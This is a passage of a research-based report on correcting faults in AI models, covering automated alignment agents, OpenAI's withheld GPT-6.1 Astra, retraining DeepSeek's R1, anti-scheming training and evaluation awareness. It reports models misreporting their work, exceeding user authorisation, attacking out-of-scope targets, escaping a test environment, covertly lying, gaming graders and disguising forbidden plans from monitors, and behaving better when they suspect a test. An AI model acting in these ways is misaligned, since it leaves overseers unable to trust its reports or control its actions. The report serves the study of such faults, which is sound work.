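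Developers who know which feature drives the fault can also try penalising the model during training whenever that feature becomes active. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two attempts at something similar. In one, the model had found a way round the penalty by the second pass through the training data. In the other, it learned to represent the same trait along different internal directions. The paper reports that removing the relevant directions outright worked better, and the misalignment did not return on a second pass. But two passes over a small data set are a short trial compared with the post-training of a frontier model.

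Researchers can also reactivate features that the bad training made less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some of them made misaligned models aligned again. Both approaches require white-box access, and adjusting features while the model is running can make its answers incoherent.

### Rewarding better behaviour more broadly

A developer that doesn't know the exact cause of a problem can try to improve the model's behaviour in general. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They added a small number of these conversations to an otherwise ordinary round of reinforcement learning at OpenAI. For comparison, they trained a second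 model from the same starting point with the same compute but without the conversations.

The first model did better than the second on 44 of 53 evaluations, covering areas such as deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. Training on health conversations alone also improved its behaviour on other subjects. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, and it suggests that a developer needn't write an example for every situation in which a model might lie.

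The researchers also tried to corrupt the model by fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. It resisted much better than a comparison model, particularly on questions outside medicine. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning may explain some of the difference, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

An outsider could write similar conversations. But to run the experiment on a frontier model, they would also need the compute to train two models and access to the rest of the training mixture, since the new material was only a small part of it.

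### Giving the repair job to Claude

Much of this work consists of having an idea, training a model, testing it and trying again, so developers have started to automate it. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) introduced an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks, with very little human help. A larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), followed in August. A later version has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

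The study covered ten faults:

- sycophancy
- giving in to jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool results (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitoring model then checked the code. If the monitor approved it, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and build on one another's methods. They continued for up to 48 hours.

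The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions. The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, so the agents could not make the model safe by making it useless.

Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

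$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{old score}}$$

A model that improves from 40% to 85% on an honesty test has closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving the model on only one test. This mattered because when the researchers let agents work towards a single test, the repairs did not carry over to new situations.

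Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. Most methods weren't very original. For example, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, a variation on a published technique.

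### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose repairs. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

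The agents had a large advantage, though. They could test an idea, see its score and improve the idea, while the humans had to submit theirs untested. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and because scores vary by chance, the highest will tend to be a lucky one.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human proposals averaged 20%. But that method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The second comparison is more relevant to a company that wants to repair a model, because the company will use the best idea it receives.

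The researchers see a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They don't claim that the agents are better at research than people. The division is attractive because an agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, plus chip time, while one person costs $1,200 for eight hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference to their results.

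### From small models to Claude

The part of the study closest to a real repair used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, had to correct all ten of the checkpoint's faults at the same time. To keep the trial quick, Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not invent new methods.

After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the checkpoint's score had risen to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The winning attempt used about 2,400 examples, while published recipes for open-weight models use at least a hundred times as many. Anthropic calls the attempt roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure.

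That ratio overstates Sonnet 5's success. Anthropic's procedure has to prepare a model for everything its customers might do, whereas the experiment corrected and measured only ten faults. The 65% score also comes from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in simulated conversations, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for Petri. In the experiments on small models, by contrast, the researchers kept Petri back as an independent check. A fairer test would compare both versions of Opus 4.8 on an evaluation that neither was trained for.

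Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others wrote training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the cheats became a method that the study reported. The monitors worked partly because the agents tended to write down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not.

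### Keeping GPT‑6.1 Astra back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them.

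GPT‑6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up before finishing a task, a habit OpenAI calls "laziness". But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could keep going without permission and use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it is still hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

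The two behaviours are closely related. If a training environment rewards finished tasks, an agent that finds a way round an obstacle scores better than one that stops. Some obstacles are bugs that the user would want the agent to work around, and others are restrictions that the user put there on purpose. If the reward depends only on whether the agent finishes, working around either kind earns the same score. OpenAI has not said that this caused the regression, which it planned to investigate. If something like it did, simply penalising persistence would bring back the laziness. OpenAI would need training tasks in which the correct response is sometimes to stop and ask.

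None of the quicker repairs would have been a good substitute. An instruction to stay within scope can fail. AISI found that GPT‑6 Astra occasionally attacked software that its instructions had ruled out. Filtering every action would require deciding automatically what each user had authorised. There was nothing to roll back because customers were still using the previous model.

OpenAI planned to keep the model underlying GPT‑6.1 Astra and put it through more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT‑6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. This avoids repeating the pre-training, which is sensible if the fault came from post-training but less so if some of it was already in the underlying model.

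Withholding a model is the only repair here that customers can't notice. It was commercially costly for OpenAI because Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news came out and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. The decision depended entirely on OpenAI's own tests and its view of how much deception was too much. Withholding the model protected customers but not necessarily anyone else, since an unreleased model can still do harm, as Hugging Face found.

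### What developers still find hard

A developer can only train against a fault it can measure. Every success in Chen and colleagues' study started with an existing benchmark. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it launched the April 2025 update, so automated researchers would have had no target to work towards. Chen and colleagues suggest building tests quickly from a few transcripts of a new fault, or training a model to predict which faults the next generation will have. Neither would help much with a fault that hardly ever appears in testing.

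Some faults also take a long time to appear. Agents can try 150 repairs for deception because each one trains in half an hour and the tests are short. If an agent only starts to exceed its authority on the second day of a task, a developer has to wait two days for each result and repeat the run many times to measure reliably how often the fault occurs. Chen and colleagues worry that work on such faults will fall behind work on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

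Later training can undo a repair. The study did not test whether its improvements survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a frontier model might go through next. Developers can make the repair the last step, but any further training to improve the model's coding or mathematics could then undo it, or would have to wait for the next version.

Using AI systems to do alignment research adds another difficulty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that these systems, even if they were trying to help, could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The developer would then be confident in a model that still had the fault. The danger is smallest where a good test can settle the question, as with most of the ten faults above, and greatest where people have to judge whether an argument for a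 model's safety is sound.

Even with good tests, two careful organisations can reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI's system card for GPT‑6 Astra describes improvements at every stage of training, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, and reports that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT‑5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulation, with the cyber classifiers off, GPT‑6 Astra completed supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as GPT‑5.6 Sol. Both results may be correct, because the tasks were different. OpenAI could add tasks like AISI's to its training, but it would then need new ones for testing.

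## Changing a model from outside the company

AISI has measured how often GPT‑6 Astra attacks software outside its task, but it can't try to repair the model because OpenAI keeps the weights private. Outsiders can test whether having the weights would be enough by trying to repair open-weight models. If they fail, they must lack something else, such as data, computing power or skill.

### Perplexity retrains R1

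In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. When users asked about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the status of Taiwan, R1 refused to answer or recited the Chinese government's position. Chinese chatbots had already done this on their own websites, but R1 also did it on users' own machines, because the behaviour was in the weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but other models would answer. R1 openly refused only 3% of them and gave a stock reply favourable to China to the other 97%.

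DeepSeek had little reason to correct this, so a repair would have to come from outside the company. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) points out that Chinese regulations require public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values".

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1, on February 18, 2025. Its experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognise questions on those topics in several languages, and ran it over its users' prompts. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, it kept only prompts that the classifier flagged with high confidence and that users had explicitly permitted it to use. This left 40,000 prompts. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek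 R1*, the company also gathered factual answers. It retrained R1 on the resulting data with Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 software.

Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test of more than 1,000 questions in several languages, in which people and language models judged whether answers were evasive or sanitised. Perplexity also reports that R1 1776 matched R1 in mathematics and reasoning. In an example from eWeek, a user asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1's answer restated China's claim to Taiwan and included no forecast, while R1 1776's answer covered possible Chinese retaliation, such as export bans.

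Unlike most outsiders, Perplexity had a large supply of real users' questions and could afford to train a model of this size, which Naseh and colleagues consider beyond academic budgets.

### What the repair missed

Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 their 10,030 prompts and found no refusals or stock replies. They then compared its answers to 600 of the prompts with answers they had obtained from the original R1 by bypassing its censorship. GPT‑4.1 judged the original R1 more accurate 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5% of the time. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. GPT‑4.1 classed both claims as false.

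These results favour the researchers' own method of getting answers, and the judges were language models that may prefer R1's style. The scores also compare the answers without counting either model's errors. But the example suggests that a model that has learned to answer every question on a subject may, as a side effect, start inventing details when it knows too little.

A more serious problem appeared in a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a program that looks for topics a model avoids. It gets the model to name some, uses each one to prompt for more, and then checks with ordinary requests whether the model refuses them. At full precision, the smaller R1 1776 refused none of the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. After 8-bit quantization, which stores each weight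 less precisely to save memory, it refused ten groups of them.

Rounding might undo the repair if retraining made many small changes to the weights. Suppose quantization allows only multiples of 0.01, and retraining moved a weight from 0.501 to 0.504. Both values round to 0.50, so the change disappears. Rager and colleagues did not establish whether this was the cause.

Perplexity's customers had been using the quantized version. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had tested the full-precision model during development and then deployed the 8-bit one. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, seven weeks after the release. The other study's 10,030 prompts also went through Perplexity's service, perhaps after the fix, which would explain why the model refused none of them.

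Perplexity had the weights, data and chips, and it removed the censorship from the model it tested. It then gave customers a different version, a mistake DeepSeek or OpenAI could also make.

### Removing refusals, keeping opinions

Many outsiders can't afford to retrain a large model, so they edit its weights directly. In a popular technique called abliteration, they find the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and change the weights to suppress it. Enthusiasts publish the edited models as "uncensored" versions.

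Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament who also teaches at National Taiwan University, tested two of them in October 2026. One was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and the other a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. He compared each with its original on pairs of statements, one consistent with the position of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and one with that of the People's Republic of China. The score for a pair is

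$$d=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{ROC statement})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{PRC statement})$$

The average runs from −1 for a model that always takes Beijing's side to +1 for one that always takes Taipei's. Subtracting the two probabilities stops a model from scoring well just because it tends to say yes.

The edit removed all of Qwen's refusals to discuss 1989 and raised its scores by 0.21 to 0.34. But the edited Qwen still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China (PRC), in English and in both Chinese scripts. The edit changed the Nvidia model's scores by no more than 0.06. That model's answers depended much more on the script of the question. The unedited Nvidia model agreed that "Taiwan is part of the PRC" with a probability of 0.91 when Ko wrote the sentence in the simplified characters used in mainland China, and 0.06 when it was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan.

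A four-sentence system prompt worked, raising the edited Qwen to between 0.93 and 0.97. Anyone running the model can add such a prompt.

Ko has a political stake in the subject, and he tested heavily compressed 2-bit versions, which may behave differently from the full models. The editors set out to stop refusals and largely succeeded, so his results don't show that they lacked skill. They had not tried to remove political bias, even if some users expected the edit to do that too.

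According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), another team went further with R1 by removing the weights most closely associated with censorship. The team reported that the model then answered political questions and largely kept its benchmark scores. Outsiders have also looked inside open models for the causes of their behavior. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a 30-question test of whether one internal feature makes a model's answers follow the Chinese government's positions.

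It is less clear which stage of training produces the bias. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven families of models before and after post-training. Six of the seven base models, which had only been pre-trained, were close to neutral between countries. One of the six was the base model for Alibaba's Qwen, which had learned mainly from Chinese text, but the finished chatbot clearly favoured China. Ko's evidence points more towards pre-training. In 740,000 web documents, he found that simplified-character text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as traditional-character text. Both could be right if a base model learns the association and post-training makes it show. An outsider who could start from a neutral base model might avoid the bias altogether, but would have to redo the post-training.

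### How much of the recipe is public

Redoing the post-training requires a recipe, and most open-weight developers publish only part of theirs. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. DeepSeek, for example, has described the order of R1's post-training: imitation of worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, further training on selected answers, and a final round of general reinforcement learning. But it hasn't published the data that taught the model to censor itself. Rager and colleagues could list the topics R1 avoided, but without that data they couldn't tell which refusals DeepSeek had intended and which had spread by accident.

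The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes much more. Its Tülu 3 is a public post-training recipe that it applied to Meta's Llama 3.1. The safety data covers 36 topics, which Rager and colleagues used to check their program's results. The program found about five in six of the topics that Tülu 3 had learned to refuse. But Tülu 3 makes only the post-training public, because Meta did the pre-training.

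The institute's Olmo 3 opens all of it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a release that includes:

- the base models and the finished ones, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights;
- checkpoints from every stage;
- the data for pre-training and for each step of post-training;
- the code for training, data processing and evaluation;
- training logs.

If Olmo 3 began to report false test results, an outsider could trace the behavior through the checkpoints and training data, then retrain the model without the suspected cause. Everything needed except the chips is free to download. An outsider trying to do the same with Qwen 3's 32-billion-parameter model couldn't start from the base model, because Alibaba hasn't released it.

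Olmo 3 is much more useful for learning how to correct a model in general than for learning how to correct Claude or ChatGPT. Its reinforcement learning covers mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. But correcting an agent like GPT‑6.1 Astra, which overstepped its users' permissions, requires large collections of simulated workplaces that the leading developers do not share. Olmo's developer also has no product with hundreds of millions of users to rate its answers, so an outsider can learn little from its training recipe about a fault like GPT‑4o's flattery.

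Some knowledge about how to post-train one model doesn't transfer to another. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is too undeveloped to predict the best settings, so they had to search for them again with each base model. For one early stage, they trained four versions at different learning rates (which control the size of each adjustment to the weights) and compared the results.

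### What post-training costs

Building the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Pre-training and the other work on the base model took 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. The institute later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce an improved version, Olmo 3.1. At the same price, that extra training would cost about $226,000.

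These figures cover only the application of an existing recipe. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the work of developing one, including failed runs and trials of different data and settings. In each stage of post-training, experiments used more than 91% of the computing time. Experiments seem to use most of the computing outside nonprofits too. The paper cites an estimate that final training runs account for only 10–23% of research computing at three major AI companies.

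Correcting a reasoning model through reinforcement learning takes especially large amounts of computation, because the model has to write a long answer before the developer can score it. Olmo 3 Think's practice answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and writing them took 87% of the energy used in its reinforcement learning. The chips that updated the weights spent about three quarters of their time waiting for answers. Post-training the Think model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the version that answers directly.

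### Could a government supply the chips?

Morrison and colleagues put the final post-training runs for the larger Olmo 3 Think at 96,561 chip-hours. This makes it possible to estimate how long the same work would take on Isambard-AI, the British government's AI supercomputer in Bristol, and on a leading developer's cluster. The estimate assumes that:

- experiments take exactly 91% of the total, so the full budget is $96{,}561/0.09\approx 1.07$ million chip-hours;
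- Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each as fast as an H100, and does nothing else;
- the developer's cluster has 100,000 similar chips, a size within the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for pre-training;
- the work spreads perfectly over all the chips, at $2 per chip-hour;
- a frontier model needs 100 times as much post-training as Olmo 3.

The last assumption is a guess, because the leading developers don't publish the figure. The budget also leaves out the cost of generating training data and an earlier stage that Olmo 3 Think shares with its sister model.

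| Work | Chip-hours | Cost | Isambard-AI | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, final runs | 97,000 | $0.2 million | 18 hours | 1 hour |
| Olmo 3 Think, with experiments | 1.07 million | $2.1 million | 8 days | 11 hours |
| Frontier model, final runs | 9.7 million | $19 million | 74 days | 4 days |
| Frontier model, with experiments | 107 million | $215 million | 2.2 years | 45 days |

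A government could easily afford to redo the post-training of a model like Olmo 3. The Allen Institute already did some of this work on Frontier, an American government supercomputer, where it generated training data using about 4.9 million chip-hours on slower chips.

A government that had the training recipe for a frontier model could repeat the final runs on Isambard-AI in about two and a half months. Without the recipe, it would also have to do the experiments and would need more than two years in total, by which time the developer would have replaced the model several times. Other scientists need the machine too, and if the government could use only a tenth of it, even the final runs would take two years.

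But many repairs need far less than this. Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 5 repaired much of an early version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. Developers need the large budget for faults that come from the reward or the training environments, because fixing those means running the reinforcement learning again.

### How far behind open models are

Outsiders' findings from open models are more useful if those models resemble the closed ones. A 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put open models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent estimates of 6 to 12 months.

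The gap can be smaller on a particular skill. In September, Willison (2026) quoted an Anthropic test of 100 tasks that involve taking control of a program through a flaw in its code. GLM‑5.3, an open-weight model from China, fully succeeded in 4% of its attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than six months earlier, in 6%. This was an internal test of one kind of hacking, and Anthropic had since released stronger models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still trailed the American leaders in AISI and CAISI's July test.

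Open models are now capable enough to have some of the faults that worry people about closed ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) mentions cybersecurity researchers who say Kimi K3 escaped its test environment. Outsiders with full access to the weights could study that behaviour and try to train it away, but they would need a lot of hardware. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that even Moonshot, the model's developer, stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling it because the company had run out of computing capacity.

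### Copies that nobody can recall

R1 1776 corrected the model only for people who chose to download it from Perplexity, and DeepSeek could not have replaced the other copies of R1 either. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT‑4o, which OpenAI rolled back, with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If someone finds a serious fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI can publish a better version and ask people to switch.

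MacCarthy argues that governments still have some power over open models. Most people get these models from a few places, such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A ban could apply to those companies and make a dangerous model inconvenient for ordinary businesses to use. He concedes that a ban would be hard to enforce abroad without international cooperation. It also wouldn't fix the model, though it could limit how many people use the faulty version.

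Later fine-tuning can also undo a repair after it has spread. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will remove any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious. The same applies to an outsider's repair. A repair can also be lost by accident, since people who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose sometimes weaken its safety training without noticing. Hugging Face lists eleven models that others have fine-tuned from R1 1776, and twelve quantized versions. Given what Rager and colleagues found in the 8-bit model, each quantized version would need its own test for censorship.

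### Fine-tuning a closed model

Some developers sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a copy of the model on its own servers. The customer can use that copy but not download it. This lets outsiders do some research on closed models. For example, Betley and colleagues were able to train GPT‑4o to misbehave through OpenAI's service.

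The developer decides which models customers can fine-tune, by what methods and on what data. It has good reason to be strict, because researchers have shown that fine-tuning through developers' services can remove a model's safeguards. Customers don't get the original training data or the reward models, so they can train against a fault but can't remove its cause. They may not even know whether the fault is in the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out that outsiders can't easily distinguish what a closed model has learned from the effects of a separate filter.

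Even a successful repair would apply only to that customer's copy, and the customer would have to start again when the developer released the next version. AISI could give OpenAI its training examples and test results, but OpenAI's engineers would decide what to do with them.

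## Checking that the correction worked

If OpenAI trained GPT‑6 Astra on AISI's examples, a better score on a rerun of AISI's test wouldn't be enough to show that the correction had worked.

### What a convincing check involves

A tester has to measure the fault before and after the change under the same conditions. AISI did this for the simplest kind of repair, a clearer prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises the results. In simulated hacking exercises, GPT‑6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. That is a fall from 12% to 0.4%. (The starting rate is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later that month, so the two sets of runs probably differed in some way.)

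A successful correction takes many runs to verify because it makes the fault rare. If a model used to misbehave 13% of the time, 22 runs in a row without misbehavior are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen ($0.87^{22}\approx 0.05$). Showing that the rate is below 0.4% takes about 750 such runs ($0.996^{750}\approx 0.05$).

The tester also needs tests that played no part in the repair. OpenAI built two of its tests for GPT‑6 Astra after the model finished training. In one, the model is doing office work and meets a barrier it should respect, such as an access-denied error. GPT‑5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT‑6 Astra in 19%. Astra can't have trained on this test, so the result is some evidence that it learned to respect barriers in general. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

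Keeping test questions out of the training data may not be enough to make a test reliable. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how developers notice bad behaviour during training, adjust the training and look again. Each adjustment can be reasonable, but after enough rounds the developer may have selected a model that looks good on whatever its staff were watching. Apollo therefore wants third-party assessments to cover the developer's decisions as well as the training data.

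A correction can also cause new faults. When OpenAI compared GPT‑6 Astra with GPT‑5.6 Sol on coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor flagged Astra less often overall but more often for searching for credentials.

OpenAI ran that comparison to predict how Astra would behave in real use. It took 54,218 past tasks, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both models write a new one while another model simulated their software tools' responses. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. An outsider who ran 500 similar tasks would expect less than one serious flag for either model, too few to tell them apart. OpenAI could measure the difference because it had records of tens of thousands of real tasks.

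### Training o3 and o4-mini not to scheme

Outsiders rarely get to help design a correction for a closed model and then test it. Apollo Research did both in a study described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

Scheming, or covertly working against the developer, is hard to measure directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. For example, an agent might knowingly leave a failed test out of its report. The researchers found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and retrained two of OpenAI's, o3 and o4-mini. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study, they started with the public versions, which had already had a lot of alignment training.

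The researchers used a method called deliberative alignment. They wrote a short list of principles and taught the models to read and reason about it before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others tell the model to report violations, to refuse and raise the alarm if it can't comply, and to accept no excuses for breaking the principles, such as serving a greater good. The researchers hoped the models would avoid scheming on principle, even when they didn't expect anyone to check.

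Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments, training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about 30-fold in each case. Different researchers had built the evaluations separately from the training tasks, using different methods.

In rare but serious failures, models still invented a principle that permitted scheming, or reasoned correctly that they weren't supposed to lie and then lied anyway.

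A second test showed a smaller reduction in deception. This internal OpenAI test uses conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, and includes prompts likely to tempt a model into deception. In some conversations, for example, a model might claim to have improved a user's code when it hasn't. The training reduced deception on this test from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two tests work differently, so the reductions aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller. But this result is probably more relevant to users, because they have conversations like these every day.

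OpenAI did most of the training and provided most of the infrastructure. Apollo built training environments and led the evaluations and analysis. During the project, it could also read a limited volume of the models' hidden chains of thought. This was unusually good access, but Apollo lost some of its independence because it was testing a correction it had helped make, and the two teams shared training and test data. The study is good evidence that outsiders can do this work, but to certify the result, a developer would still want a second outside body that had no part in the training.

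### When the model suspects a test

The models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. After the anti-scheming training, they wrote more often in their chains of thought that someone might be testing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning to improve their abilities also made them write this more often.

To test whether these suspicions affected its behavior, the researchers edited o3's chain of thought. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that removing the reasoning about tests raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

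If suspicion affected the repaired model as much as the original, it would cut the rate by less than half, so it probably doesn't explain most of the 30-fold drop. But the repaired model may respond more strongly. OpenAI concludes that suspicion could explain some of the improvement.

Suspicion can even make a useless repair look successful. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. The fault rate that the tester measures is

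$$r=a\,r_{\text{suspicious}}+(1-a)\,r_{\text{unsuspecting}}$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 10% of runs, the measured fault rate is 9%. If retraining makes it suspect a test in 90% of runs and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 1%. Users would still encounter the fault 10% of the time, as long as the model didn't suspect they were testing it.

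More tests of the same kind won't solve this. A model may behave differently in tests because it has overfitted to their quirks, or because it is strategically hiding something. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an evaluator who sees only the model's behaviour in tests can't tell which. More realistic tests would help up to a point, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A model that knew this could reasonably suspect a test when given such a task, however realistic the details.

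Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has grown since the early tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. It puts awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model.

Apollo and OpenAI returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes an agent from earlier research that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody could see the mistake until the coin was somewhere else. Similarly, a language model that seeks its grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the developer's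 goal, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

The researchers fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents that changed its beliefs about what the grader rewards, then checked whether its behaviour followed the grader. According to Apollo Research, the study found that reinforcement learning of the kind that developers use on production models increases this reward-seeking. So if developers try to correct a model with more reinforcement learning, better test scores might mean that the model has become better at pleasing graders.

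### What an evaluator can't tell from outputs alone

An evaluator who sees only outputs gets one overall fault rate, which includes any runs in which the model suspected a test. With the chain of thought, the evaluator can at least exclude the runs in which the model wrote down that suspicion. OpenAI did this with its simulated coding tasks, where GPT‑6 Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and GPT‑5.6 Sol in 2.8%. On the tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

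An evaluator with white-box access can make the model less suspicious that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Apollo Research reports that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. White-box access can also reveal suspicion that the model doesn't write down. In one Anthropic analysis of Mythos Preview, the rate of unwritten awareness was 6.5%, against 0.8% for written awareness. Transformer reported a rate of 29% for the same model, so the rate evidently depends a lot on the method and the tests.

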